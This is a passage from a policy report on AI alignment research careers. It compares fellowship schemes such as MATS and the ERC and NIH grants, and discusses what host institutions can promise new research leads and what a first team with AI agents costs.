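Many people want to enter the field. MATS, a non-profit that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, says it had 631 alumni by August 2026. That is more people than McAleese counted in the whole technical field a year earlier, although some of the alumni work on policy. MATS accepted 4.3 per cent of applicants to its summer 2025 programme.

Employers say they lack people who can supervise these newcomers. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so organisations with money to spare still hire mainly people who can set an agenda and work without supervision. Some larger organisations had room to train more people, but internal headcount limits held them back.

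Job advertisements fit this account. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations. Of these, 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles and 6 per cent (about four jobs) were open to people early in their careers. The sample is small, and organisations often fill senior jobs without advertising them.

In the January 2026 episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd called people who can quickly become research leads and managers "the limiting constraint". He believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports.

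Much of this evidence comes from an organisation that raises money to train researchers, and it consists of impressions. Nobody has published a count of unfilled lead positions. Some evidence also points the other way. In a comment on his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd gives MATS's acceptance rate for mentors as 27 per cent for winter 2026, down from 100 per cent in summer 2022. Many more people were therefore willing to mentor than MATS took on, either because it had no room for them or because it did not think them good enough. The shortage may be of leads whom employers and funders trust.

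The word "lead" also covers two skills: opening new lines of research, and managing people and projects. MATS calls researchers with the first skill "connectors" and those with the second "amplifiers". Its third type, "iterators", develop existing lines through experiments, and Teichman found that employers mostly wanted them. According to Kidd, organisations seldom hire connectors because anyone good at that work is usually running something already. He says amplifiers are most in demand at organisations with 10 to 30 staff. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the day-to-day work.

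Employers are thus currently short of people who can direct others, and they expect a shortage of people who can set agendas. A fellowship that frees researchers' time would mainly help produce people who can set agendas, while one that gives them staff would also help produce people who can direct others.

### How people become leads

**Promotion inside a company.** Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. If a team triples and each manager still manages the same number of people, two out of three managers at the end of the year are new. Companies therefore promote people to lead quickly, and the new leads learn to manage by doing it. They work on problems the company considers important, and the company can reassign them.

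**Founding an organisation.** Researchers often start an organisation because few employers will hire them to pursue their own agenda. Apollo Research, a non-profit that MATS alumni co-founded in 2023, had about 19 technical staff two years later. MATS reports that 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded an active AI safety start-up. Founders become leads immediately, but they also have to raise money and run the organisation.

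Kidd argues that the field gives founders too little status and pay, and that funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. A critic replied in the comments that good founders first need a deep understanding of the problem, which they can develop and demonstrate by writing. The critic expected that encouraging young people to found companies would mostly produce firms selling training environments to the large AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such firms, against about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, but the critic predicted many more of these firms within a year or two. They disagree about whether founders can learn research judgement while running an organisation or need it beforehand.

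Some alignment research leads hold faculty posts. McAleese's list includes 16 university groups, with an average of about eight people. Professors get a permanent job and a steady supply of doctoral students, which the other routes rarely offer. Some combine this route with another. For example, Jacob Steinhardt, whose university group had nine people, also co-founded Transluce, a non-profit with about 15.

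**An extension after a short mentored programme.** The MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months, with $7,680 a month and money for computing. More than 80 per cent of these applications succeed. The extra time also helps employers judge fellows. Teichman's interviewees said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

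Fellows keep a mentor during the extension, so it mostly helps apprentices become what Laudel and Gläser call colleagues. MATS reports that 75 per cent of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. That figure includes people who have never directed anyone, and MATS selects so strictly that many of these alumni would probably have found such work anyway.

### Schemes that aim at independence

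Several schemes in or near alignment offer more independence than a first research placement does:

| Scheme | Length | Money and compute | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year; computing with no preset limit | MATS offices in London, Berkeley and Washington, DC |
| AI2050 Early Career Fellowship | 2 years (2024 cohort) | Up to $300,000 in total (2024 cohort) | The fellow's own university |
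| Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship (paused) | A postdoctoral appointment | $80,000 a year, plus $10,000 for research costs, including computing | A university in the US, UK or Canada |
| PIBBSS and Iliad residency | 6 weeks | Help with applying for money to start a research group | Two alignment research organisations |

MATS announced its Residency in August 2026 for up to 30 people a year. The Bridge track is for experienced people moving into AI safety from other work, the Anchor track gives researchers one or two years to pursue their own agenda, and the Incubation track is for people founding a new agenda or organisation. The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet. MATS asks applicants what they would do if rejected, and their answers could later help it judge the Residency's effect.

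Among MATS's tracks, only Incubation clearly aims to produce research leads. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* recommends the Anchor track to people who want to scale up their ideas "without becoming a manager". Incubation applicants submit a 90-day plan stating when they would stop or change direction. MATS then helps them raise money and launch, or close the project in an orderly way.

Residents have a wide choice of topic and generous resources, but about every 12 weeks they must submit evidence of their work to a panel of MATS staff and outside advisers, who recommend whether support should continue, according to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*. An Emmy Noether group leader has one such review in six years. MATS says it wants residents to take risks without fear of unconventional results, but whether they feel able to will depend largely on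 how the panel treats someone who has little to show after six months.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, awards the AI2050 fellowships. Schmidt Futures, another of their organisations, described the 2024 early-career award as support for postdocs and researchers who do not yet have tenure. In the 2025 round, 21 early-career and seven senior fellows shared $18 million over three years, according to the University of Cambridge. The 2026 round has 22 early-career and six senior fellows, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

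AI2050 covers the benefits of AI broadly, including in biology and medicine, so only some of its fellows work on alignment. Many already lead groups. The three winners covered in Kohlhaas (2026), *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, were all on the faculty at Carnegie Mellon University. For them the award works much like a larger Sloan Fellowship, adding money and prestige to a post they already have. Schmidt Sciences cites Steinhardt, a former early-career fellow, as an example of its fellows' impact, but as a professor with a research group, he was well placed to co-found Transluce without the award.

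The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, funds ordinary postdoctoral appointments. The institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists four winners from the classes of 2022 to 2024. The stipend is about half the lowest salary in the MATS Residency, and the research money is too little to hire anyone. In 2026 the institute paused all its fellowships to reconsider them and gave no restart date.

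Unusually, winners also had to promise to give half their pay to charity if they joined a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing, even on a safety team. The institute believes such moves do net harm, so an evaluator who counted company team leads as successes would judge the same fellow's career very differently than the institute would.

The shortest scheme tests whether someone can set a research agenda before anyone pays for a team. *PIBBSS research residency 2026* describes six weeks in which mathematicians and other researchers work with a mentor and write a research proposal in mathematical alignment. Iliad then helps them apply to outside funders, including for money to start new groups. The residency costs little per person, but its results depend on whether other funders want to pay for those groups.

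### How alignment differs from biomedicine

Alignment has no shared mark of independence like the R01 grant. When judging candidates, Teichman's interviewees relied most on having worked with them or on a strong reference from a trusted colleague. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A good researcher who is unknown in the field may therefore struggle to get a lead position, and a fellowship's name will help only if employers trust the people who chose the fellows. Evaluators also lack a public record of who has become independent, like the one NIH's grant database provides for biomedicine.

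Few fellows could move on to a tenure-track post. If a scheme produced ten people a year and each needed to start a university group, within two years they would need 20 groups, more than the 16 on McAleese's list. Universities do hire alignment researchers as general computer scientists, but those candidates compete with all other computer scientists.

AI companies pay far more than universities or most non-profits, and their work interests many of the same researchers. A biomedical postdoc who misses a K99 may have to leave research to earn more, whereas an alignment researcher who misses a fellowship may get a higher salary and more computing power on a company's safety team. Teichman's interviewees said that nobody outside the leading companies can study how to build safety methods into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the system worse at coding.

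Tools and methods change quickly. Some company teams told Teichman that the way they work had "completely changed" in three years. People in the field also doubt they have decades to plan for. Kidd said in January 2026 that MATS used about 2033 as its central estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and took seriously a 20 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2028. A nine-year group that started in 2027 would run until 2036, about three years after that central estimate.

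Rapid change is a stronger argument against awarding funding slowly than against funding researchers for years. MATS set up the Residency because it thinks some of the most important problems take years of concentrated work. It planned to make offers within about two months of the application deadline, whereas ERC winners wait 14 months to sign their grant agreements.

Senior people in alignment are young because the field is young. McAleese agreed with a reader, who remembered at most 30 people working on extreme risks from AI in 2015, that the count of about 50 for that year was too high, so hardly anyone can have led an alignment group for more than ten years. The median MATS fellow is 27, while the median scientist winning a first R01 is about 42. Very few leads are close to retirement, so new lead positions come almost entirely from growth, and a funding cut would close off most of them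 at once. New leads also have few experienced managers to learn from.

### Leading part of a larger project

Space physicists also depend on short-term grants, and many have no permanent university post. Raptis, Gasque and colleagues (2026), in *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists*, surveyed 30 established researchers in the field who finished their PhDs between 1972 and 2016, and interviewed eight mid-career and senior researchers. All participants were volunteers who had stayed in the field, so the study did not include people who failed to become independent.

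Many of them described their first grant or fellowship as principal investigator as a turning point. Sophie Musset said that a successful NASA proposal had "proved that my ideas are viable and can be funded". Most also thought young researchers have a harder time now than they did, and 20 of the 30 surveyed called the present environment clearly more difficult. Many remembered low success rates and uncertain jobs in their own early careers, but the expectation that another opportunity would come had helped them carry on.

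That expectation has weakened. NASA's early-career grant in the field funded 13 of 47 proposals in 2022 and 5 of 88 in 2024, and the agency does not run the competition every year. Alignment researchers face similar uncertainty when a funder pauses its fellowships without giving a restart date, and each pause matters more because there are so few schemes.

Raptis and colleagues recommend regular grants for new principal investigators, together with named leadership roles inside large projects. A young scientist in such a role would define some of the project's research questions, control part of its money, direct some of its staff and have protected time for their own ideas. Several survey respondents had suggested something similar because they worried that large team grants were replacing small individual ones and leaving young scientists as contributors to other people's programmes.

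This option would suit the larger alignment teams, which already have the staff, computing power and money. It would also relieve overloaded managers. A manager with 18 direct reports could put three of them in charge of five colleagues each, and then supervise only those three directly. The new leads would practise directing others without changing employer, and the field would not need a new organisation for each of them.

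Nobody has tested whether such roles produce independent leaders. The scientists in the survey more often credited their own grants, and Raptis and colleagues present the roles as an addition to individual grants. They also warn that researchers whose jobs depend on one senior person find it harder to pursue independent ideas or complain about working conditions. A team leader inside a company or non-profit could face the same problem, because whoever gave them the responsibility can take it back unless the host has promised otherwise.

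## Getting commitments from the host institution

A new research lead needs space, permission to hire, relief from other duties and a job after the award ends, and only the host institution can provide these. Without them, a fellow with a grant but no standing may see a senior colleague absorb the new team into an existing programme. The department may also load the fellow with teaching and administration, or let the contract lapse when the grant runs out. Funders therefore ask hosts to promise these provisions in writing.

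Some hosts are unprepared. For the EURECIA project, Nedeva, Braun and colleagues surveyed and interviewed the first winners of ERC grants (*Understanding and Assessing the Impact and Outcomes of the ERC*, 2012). One winner lost about a year changing hosts to build a group, and another said their institute lacked the resources for such a large team.

### What the schemes ask for

NIH checks the host's promises before it releases the R00 money. The hiring university must offer a tenure-track post and let the fellow spend at least 75 per cent of their time on research, not all of which has to go to the R00 project. It must describe the start-up package in detail, and the head of department must write a letter setting out plans for the fellow's career. The university must also confirm that the job does not depend on the award. This protects the fellow if NIH ends the grant, which it can do when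 the grant no longer fits its priorities.

NIH will not fund the R00 if the university's commitment looks inadequate. The university can apply as late as two months before the R00 is due to start, and NIH typically takes up to 60 days to explain a refusal, so a fellow with a poor offer might not find out until the K99 has almost ended. NIH suggests discussing the terms with its staff before finalising the offer.

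Every ERC applicant needs a letter of support from a host institution, which the ERC describes as binding. The 2027 form requires the signature of the institution's legal representative, so a head of department's signature is not enough. If the applicant wins, the host signs a grant agreement with the ERC and a supplementary agreement with the PI.

The ERC's (2022) model for the second document requires the host to engage the PI for the whole project and guarantee their scientific independence. Under it, the PI controls the budget, selects and supervises the team, publishes as senior author, applies for other money and has access to suitable space. Hosts don't have to use the model, but the ERC says it reflects the PI's minimum rights under the grant. The model includes no commitments beyond the end of the project. Hiring must follow the host's usual management practices, so slow procedures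 could still hold a new group back.

Under the model, disputes go to the national courts, normally in the host's country. Few young researchers would want to sue their employer, so their right to take the grant elsewhere is a more practical remedy. The host can refuse the transfer only if national law prevents it.

For the NIH Early Independence Award, the host must commit in writing to giving the fellow an independent post that starts no later than the award. The fellow must control the award's budget and the project's space and resources, and the post should involve little teaching or administration. NIH also expects the host to provide support staff and mentoring. Reviewers look closely at what the host offers as a sign of its commitment.

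The limit of two applications per institution makes the host's backing more meaningful, because each nomination uses half the university's allowance. But NIH defines an institution by its registration number, so a medical school, a dental school and a hospital with separate numbers could submit six applications between them.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's national research funder, expects hosts of its Future Leaders Fellowships to give the fellow a lasting post. That is closer to what fellows want than a job for the length of the grant, but it is harder to enforce. If the post is due only when the fellowship ends, the funder has no money left to withhold.

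| | R00 | ERC Starting Grant | Early Independence Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promises | Tenure-track post, normal start-up package, 75% of time for research | Post for the length of the grant, control of money, staff and publications | Independent post, space, support staff, mentoring |
| Where the host makes them | Application for the R00 | Signed letter, then agreements with the ERC and the PI | Application for the award |
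| Who checks | NIH staff, before the R00 starts | Mainly the PI, once the project is running | Reviewers, before the award |
| If the host falls short | NIH withholds the money | The PI can move the grant or go to court | The application may fail; a fellow who already has the award can transfer it within the US |

Requiring a host's signature also gives hosts a veto. The University of Lausanne's vice-rector for research signs the ERC letters, but candidates in the social and political sciences must first pass an internal selection, according to the university's *Procédure SSP d'obtention des lettres de soutien institutionnel ERC StG 2027* (2026). Nedeva and colleagues found similar screening elsewhere and warn that hosts that put forward only likely winners may exclude the risky projects the ERC wants to fund.

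In alignment, an application from a candidate whose agenda conflicts with the host's might never reach the funder. The K99/R00 partly avoids this problem because fellows choose their R00 host after winning the award.

### Portability as bargaining power

A grant is portable if the fellow can take it to another host. Suppose a fellow at University A wins a five-year, €1.5 million ERC grant, of which €300,000 is for the host's overheads. University A offers a contract that ends with the grant, while Institute B offers a permanent post, subject to a review in the fourth year.

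If the grant were not portable, the fellow would have to give up €1.5 million to accept B's offer. B might also lose interest in someone who came without money. A would know this and have little reason to improve its terms.

If the grant is portable, A risks losing the overheads, the new group and the prestige. It could offer to pay the fellow's salary for two years after the grant, at a cost of perhaps €150,000, and still be better off than if the fellow left. Some of the overheads pay for real costs such as space, so A's loss would be less than €300,000. The fellow can now choose between two better offers, and neither host has broken a rule.

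Fellows' bargaining power shrinks as the host receives the money. After four years, only €60,000 of overheads remains, so A would no longer gain financially by promising €150,000. Fellows should therefore negotiate what happens after the grant before they sign anything, and get the host's answer in writing.

The threat to leave must also be believable. Only three of the 30 grant holders whom Nedeva and colleagues interviewed had moved before starting their projects, all in the social sciences and humanities. Huber and colleagues also found that most winners stayed put. Some already had an excellent environment, while others had children or partners with jobs. An experimental physicist said moving the equipment to Paris would take two years. Nedeva and colleagues think some of those who stayed must have been in poor environments.

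The ERC's model agreement makes it slightly easier for a PI to change hosts. The old host must agree on a plan for transferring intellectual property. If the PI and the funder ask, it must also hand over equipment bought and used only for the project, in return for the equipment's undepreciated value.

Many alignment researchers work mainly with code and rented computing power, so they could move more easily than a physicist. But a fellow inside an AI company may depend on unreleased models and internal software that the company would not let a competitor's employee use. That fellow could take the funding elsewhere but might be unable to continue the project.

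### Do hosts deliver?

The studies of ERC hosts show how hosts treated grant holders, especially whether winning a grant led to a better job. They were not designed to check whether each host kept the commitments in its letter.

In EURECIA, whether an ERC grant helped its holder get a promotion or a permanent post depended heavily on the country. Nedeva and colleagues recorded nine cases in which it seemed to, seven of them in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Universities there can promote their own lecturers step by step, and they benefit from keeping someone with a grant. In Germany and Austria, the grant led at most to a longer fixed-term contract. Junior posts there were often temporary, and researchers usually had to move to another university to become professors. One German grant holder complained that their university treated the grant as a qualification, like an Emmy Noether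 group, with no link to a permanent post, although other universities had offered professorships.

These numbers are small and come from the ERC's first rounds, and Nedeva and colleagues had trouble separating the grant's influence from other causes. Two Dutch researchers who had not applied to the ERC but had won other prestigious grants advanced in the same way. Still, a host cannot easily promise a kind of post that its career system lacks.

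The strength of the institution mattered too. Nedeva and colleagues sorted universities and research institutes into three groups:

- **Top institutions** changed little. They already had ways to support strong researchers and simply extended them to ERC grant holders. Some restricted applications because they worried that large grants would unbalance their departments.
- **Institutions just below the top** responded most. Some let grant holders skip career steps or created research-only posts for them, which strained space and budgets and risked resentment among colleagues.
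- **Weak institutions** mostly lacked the money and the flexible hiring rules to respond as a whole. A grant could create a good group there, but the institution around it stayed the same.

An ambitious host that is not yet famous may offer a fellow more than a famous one would, but it may also find its promises harder to afford.

A later, larger study covered both careers and personnel policies. The consultancy ICF conducted it for the ERC between 2017 and early 2019, with the University of Twente's Center for Higher Education Policy Studies (CHEPS) and other partners. One aim was to find out whether hosts developed special policies for grant holders (University of Twente, 2017).

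The ERC's *Annual Report 2018* (2022) summarises a survey of 75 personnel departments at host institutions. Almost all hosts had the same recruitment and promotion policies for people on ERC projects as for everyone else. A few offered better pay, money to speed up promotion, or more control over hiring.

ICF's *Survey of HR departments* (2017) asked whether policies differed in areas such as selection panels, career advice and appraisal. The answers don't show whether universities kept their promises to grant holders, because a university could have the same policies in all these areas and still provide all the space and research time it had promised, or neither. The departments were also reporting on their own institutions.

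Yet 71 per cent of researchers with completed Starting or Consolidator Grants moved to a more senior position between the start and end of the project. On average, they became full professors earlier in their careers than a comparison group of similar scientific quality, matched by field, academic age, gender and national career system. Hosts probably promoted them under the ordinary rules and counted the grant as evidence of merit. Some of their lead over the comparison group may still be a selection effect.

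The ICF study also covered the grant holders' teams, and found that 35 per cent of postdocs continued to move upwards after leaving an ERC project, typically to lead teams of their own. That is encouraging for a funder who wants more research leads, but the ERC's summary includes no figure for similar postdocs in other groups.

Most team members moved to new institutions when the grant ended. Eurodoc, a European association of early-career researchers, reported that experts at a workshop on the study's preliminary results agreed that ERC grants help the careers of PIs, but could not say the same of the junior researchers PIs hire. The host's main commitments are to the fellow, so a funder that wants a group to produce further leads may need to ask for commitments to the team too.

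### What an alignment host could promise

Alignment fellows could work in companies, non-profits, universities or government institutes. Each academic promise has an equivalent there, but the hosts that would find it hardest to keep vary:

| Promise | Academic model | Possible terms for an alignment host | Hardest for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting role | Tenure-track post (R00) | An open-ended contract, or a year's salary if the host ends the role | Small non-profits |
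| Computing power | Start-up package and laboratory | A fixed monthly amount that the fellow allocates | Universities and small non-profits |
| Say over hiring | The PI selects and supervises the team (ERC) | A stated number of posts, with the final choice left to the fellow | Companies and government institutes with limits on headcount |
| Freedom to publish | Senior authorship (ERC) | A review with a deadline and a short list of reasons for refusal | Companies and government institutes |
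| Control of the agenda | Independent post, with 75 or 80% of time for research | No reassignment during the award without the fellow's consent | Companies |
| Legal sponsorship | The host employs the PI and holds the grant | An established organisation does both for a group that is not yet a legal entity | New groups |
| Visas | The host documents that the fellow's visa covers the whole award (R00) | The same, plus help if the fellow changes host | Small or new organisations |

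Some alignment programs already publish similar terms. MATS's Residency provides a salary and computing power, but it reviews residents often, so they have less security than an R00 holder with a tenure-track post.

**Non-profits** can probably offer the most freedom over the agenda and publication, since they often exist to do the kind of research the fellow does. They are less able to promise a lasting role, because most are small and many depend on a few donors. NIH expects an R00 host to have a history of outside research funding. An alignment funder that copied this rule would exclude many newer organisations, some of which might suit a fellow well. The funder could instead pay for a reserve, such as six months' salary for the fellow and their staff, which the host could spend only if it had to close the group.

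Universities can offer the usual academic package but may have little computing power. A funder can solve this by buying computing power directly and giving the fellow control of the account, so that no department can withdraw it and the fellow can take what is left to another host.

Government institutes may offer stable employment, but a new minister can change their priorities, and security rules can restrict what their staff publish. Some cannot accept a fellowship's money. For example, K99 fellows who take an independent post in NIH's own laboratories lose the R00, because NIH pays its own scientists from a separate budget. A funder should check for such rules before it approves a host.

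A fellow without a suitable employer may need two hosts. The ERC's model agreement allows an employer to lend a PI to the institution that holds the grant, but the employer must then sign the agreement too. Similarly, an established charity could employ an alignment fellow who works in another organisation's office. The agreement would have to state which organisation provides staff, computing power and sick pay, because each might otherwise leave these to the other.

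Visas affect all the other promises. A fellow whose right to stay in a country depends on one employer can't easily use a rival offer to negotiate, even with a portable grant. For the R00, the hiring institution must document that the fellow can remain in the United States until the award ends. An alignment funder could also pay for each fellow to consult a lawyer, before signing a contract, about what changing hosts would involve.

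### Promises a company can make but not easily keep

A large AI company can keep many promises more easily than a university can. It can pay well, sponsor visas, hire staff and provide far more computing power than most academic departments. Promises of freedom to publish, control of the agenda and a guaranteed share of computing power are doubtful because they become hard to keep only later.

A company may sincerely offer a fellow freedom to publish and then find that a result would help a competitor, embarrass the company or reveal how to get round its safeguards. It may promise to let fellows choose their own agenda and then need everyone who understands a particular model to work on its next release. The managers who made the promise may have left, and their successors may see the promise as an obstacle.

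An outside funder has little power to enforce the company's commitments. The €300,000 of overheads that might persuade a university would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on computing. The fellow's right to move the grant elsewhere adds only modest pressure if the research depends on the company's own models. Breaches can also be hard to detect, because confidentiality rules may stop the fellow from explaining why a paper never appeared.

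In July 2023, for example, OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The team had a public promise from the company's leaders, but no outside body could enforce it.

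Companies have a reason to keep their commitments, because they compete for a small number of researchers, who talk to one another. A company known for blocking safety papers would find it harder to recruit. This pressure works best for well-known researchers with other offers, and a new research lead on a first fellowship has less leverage.

The company will sometimes be right to refuse publication. A paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards could do harm, so a funder should not demand an unconditional right to publish. The contract could instead give the company 30 days to object, limit its objections to security, personal data and other people's confidential information, and allow the fellow to publish if the company does not object in time. An outside reviewer, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could settle disputes. Even under these terms, the company would still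 control what the fellow is allowed to see.

The fellow can rely more on promises that the company keeps at the start or agrees to pay for breaking. For example, it could hire two staff for the fellow's group before the award begins, or agree to pay the fellow a year's salary if it reassigns them against their wishes. The payment would be too small to stop a large company from reorganising, but it would give the fellow a year to find another host and continue the agenda there.

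## Deciding which features to carry over to alignment

Most features of academic fellowships work because of conditions at universities. For instance, NIH can withhold the R00 money until a department hires the fellow because departments want the money and have independent posts to offer. Where alignment lacks the conditions a feature depends on, a funder has to change the feature or leave it out.

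| Feature | Condition it relies on | Does alignment meet it? | Verdict | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-phase money released on a job offer | Employers want the money and offer a standard independent post | Partly; large companies don't need the money | Adapt | Hosts give fellows a new title but nobody to direct |
| Five-year length | The problem stays worth solving for five years | Not reliably | Adapt | Fellows stick to a plan they no longer believe in |
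| Team budget | Staff are the main cost | Less and less | Adapt | Fellows run many AI agents but never supervise a person |
| Protected time | Teaching and administration crowd out research | Mainly in universities | Adapt | Fellows spend most of the week on fundraising or the host's projects |
| Mentored first phase | Mentors have time to spare | No | Drop | New fellows still ask a senior colleague what to work on |
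| Portability | Several hosts could support the same work | Mostly, except inside AI companies | Carry over | Nobody moves and hosts' terms never improve |
| Forced turnover | Other employers have posts for group leaders | No | Drop | Without it, institutes stop appointing new leads |
| Mixed cohort with senior company | Fellows and senior people can meet often | In a few cities | Carry over | Fellows' agendas grow more alike |
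| Prestigious label | Employers know and trust the name | Not for a new scheme | Adapt | Employers interview fellows no more often than near-losers |
| Follow-up of near-losers | They can reapply, and the funder can find them | Yes, if the rules allow it | Carry over | The funder loses touch with them within two years |

### Money that waits for a job

A non-profit with five staff might respond to an offer like the R00 much as a university department does, but a large AI company probably wouldn't. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough estimates of annual pay, from about $50,000 for postdocs to over $30 million for the most sought-after researchers. A company that pays salaries near the top of that range has little reason to create a lead position to get a few hundred thousand dollars. Alignment also has no equivalent of the tenure-track post, so a host could meet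 a loosely worded condition by changing someone's job title.

A funder could instead choose the winner first, allow a year to find a host, and release the money once the host has offered a lead role in writing. The role should give the fellow their own agenda, the final say in hiring at least two people, and a fixed amount of computing power. An organisation founded by the fellow could qualify as the host if an established charity employs the staff. If a company offers such a role and pays for the team itself, the field still gains a lead and the funder can spend the money on somebody else.

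Alignment employers hire irregularly, and some have headcount limits. Fellows who are still negotiating when the year ends should therefore get an automatic extension, or they will have to accept whatever the last host offers.

Fellows should also be able to take the money to another host. This strengthens their position in negotiations, and each move means only some paperwork and a few lost weeks for the funder.

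### A training phase that already exists

The K99 phase gives postdocs up to two more years with a mentor. In alignment, several shorter programmes already do similar work:

- MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month in its autumn 2026 programme, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. It now runs three programmes a year.
- Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the *Astra Fellowship*. It lasts five months and provides $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month for computing.
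- OpenAI is running a safety fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027, with mentors from the company.
- Anthropic's fellows work for four months on projects that fit the company's priorities.

These programmes mostly lead to jobs on other people's teams. The forum user bruce (2026) reports in *Astra Fellowship* that 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort found full-time work in AI safety. According to *Anthropic Fellows program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the company's notice, more than 40 per cent of its first cohort joined Anthropic. Neither figure has a comparison group. Both are good results for programmes that bring people into the field, but they don't show that anyone became a research lead.

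One argument for a longer mentored phase is that five months is hardly enough time to build a record separate from a mentor's. But a new mentored phase would compete for senior researchers who can supervise, the people already in shortest supply. MATS reports that AI automation is making this shortage worse by raising the standard that new researchers have to meet.

An independence fellowship can therefore leave out this phase and recruit from the existing programmes, judging candidates on what they have done since. Among those programmes, Astra's "independent" route comes closest to an independent second phase. Constellation offers it to people with several years of full-time work in the field, who choose a neglected problem and get support from Constellation's staff instead of a mentor.

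New leads still need help managing people. Fewer than half of the NIH Early Independence awardees felt ready to manage technical staff when they applied. An experienced research manager from any field could meet each fellow every fortnight, which would take no time from alignment's few senior researchers.

### How long to commit

Ambitious research takes years to produce results. HHMI's investigators pulled ahead of the comparison group only after four or five years, and the ERC's gains, if they are real, mostly took seven or more to appear. New leads also have to hire people and learn to manage them before the group produces much. With a two-year grant, they would be looking for another within months of their first hire. Ghirelli and colleagues describe a study of professors in Luxembourg whose output rose 31 per cent after they won a national grant, but fell again around five years later.

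However, a five-year plan in alignment may be out of date by its third year. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. If that pace held, the five years from 2027 would bring more than nine years of progress at the old rate. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals, but few people would want to be bound until 2032 by a research plan they wrote in 2026.

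The case for long terms rests mostly on the person being funded, and a funder can commit to someone for five years without committing to the agenda in their application. This works if a lead's skills outlast any one method. Someone who is good at choosing problems and running a group will probably adapt when a method stops being useful, but someone whose only strength is knowing that method may not. Interviewers should therefore ask candidates what they would do if their approach failed in the first year.

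Three guaranteed years followed by two more after a review would be a reasonable compromise. Emmy Noether groups already have a review after three years. Reviewers should ask whether the fellow leads people well and whether the work still matters, and should not penalise a change of topic. MATS's much more frequent reviews suit people who are testing an idea, but someone who has to prove progress every 12 weeks will hesitate to hire a beginner.

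On a fixed budget, longer terms mean fewer fellows. At $400,000 per fellow per year, $24 million pays for 20 people for three years or 12 people for five. If a funder started with 20 and ended five awards after the review, supporting the other 15 for two more years would cost another $12 million.

The fellowship should end after five years, but the fellow shouldn't have to leave. EMBL can make its leaders leave after nine years because universities in many countries can hire them. Few alignment organisations could take on a whole group. Turnover also matters less in a growing field. An institute with 45 groups and a nine-year limit frees five places a year. If it grew by 21 per cent a year, McAleese's growth estimate for the whole technical field, it would add nine places in the first year without making anyone leave. If growth stopped, institutes would need turnover more, but leaders who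 had to leave would find it even harder to get another post.

### What a first team costs now

An ERC Starting Grant pays about €300,000 a year, most of which has traditionally gone on people. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have added a large new cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values its median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day. Over 230 working days that is about $550,000 per researcher, more than a Starting Grant pays a year for a whole team.

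A fellow probably doesn't need that much. OpenAI's figure uses list prices, and the company's own costs are presumably lower. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, but running time is a poor measure of the quality of the results. A fellow could also use cheaper models for routine work.

However, the figure covers only agents, and alignment experiments also need computing power. The value of the agents that OpenAI's researchers use has also been doubling about once a month recently, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Three more doublings would raise $2,400 a day to $19,200.

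The table shows what a small team might cost in a year. It assumes that everyone earns $155,000, the lowest salary in the MATS Residency, and leaves out overheads and employment taxes.

| Team | Salaries | Agents and other computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow and one colleague, with a fixed $400,000 | $310,000 | $90,000 | $400,000 |
| Fellow and two colleagues, each with the MATS fellowship's computing allowance | $465,000 | $288,000 | $753,000 |
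| Fellow and two colleagues, each with Astra's computing allowance | $465,000 | $540,000 | $1,005,000 |
| Fellow and two colleagues, each using agents like the median OpenAI researcher | $465,000 | $1,656,000 | $2,121,000 |

With $400,000, the fellow and one colleague would each have about $200 a day for all their computing, a twelfth of what the median OpenAI researcher uses on agents alone. A funder that copied the size of a Starting Grant would therefore give its fellows far fewer resources, relative to researchers elsewhere, than the ERC does.

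Equal allowances would also suit few people. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, nearly ten times the median. If the funder provided a shared pool and reset it every year, fellows with large experiments could use what others don't need.

### Who belongs in a team that includes agents

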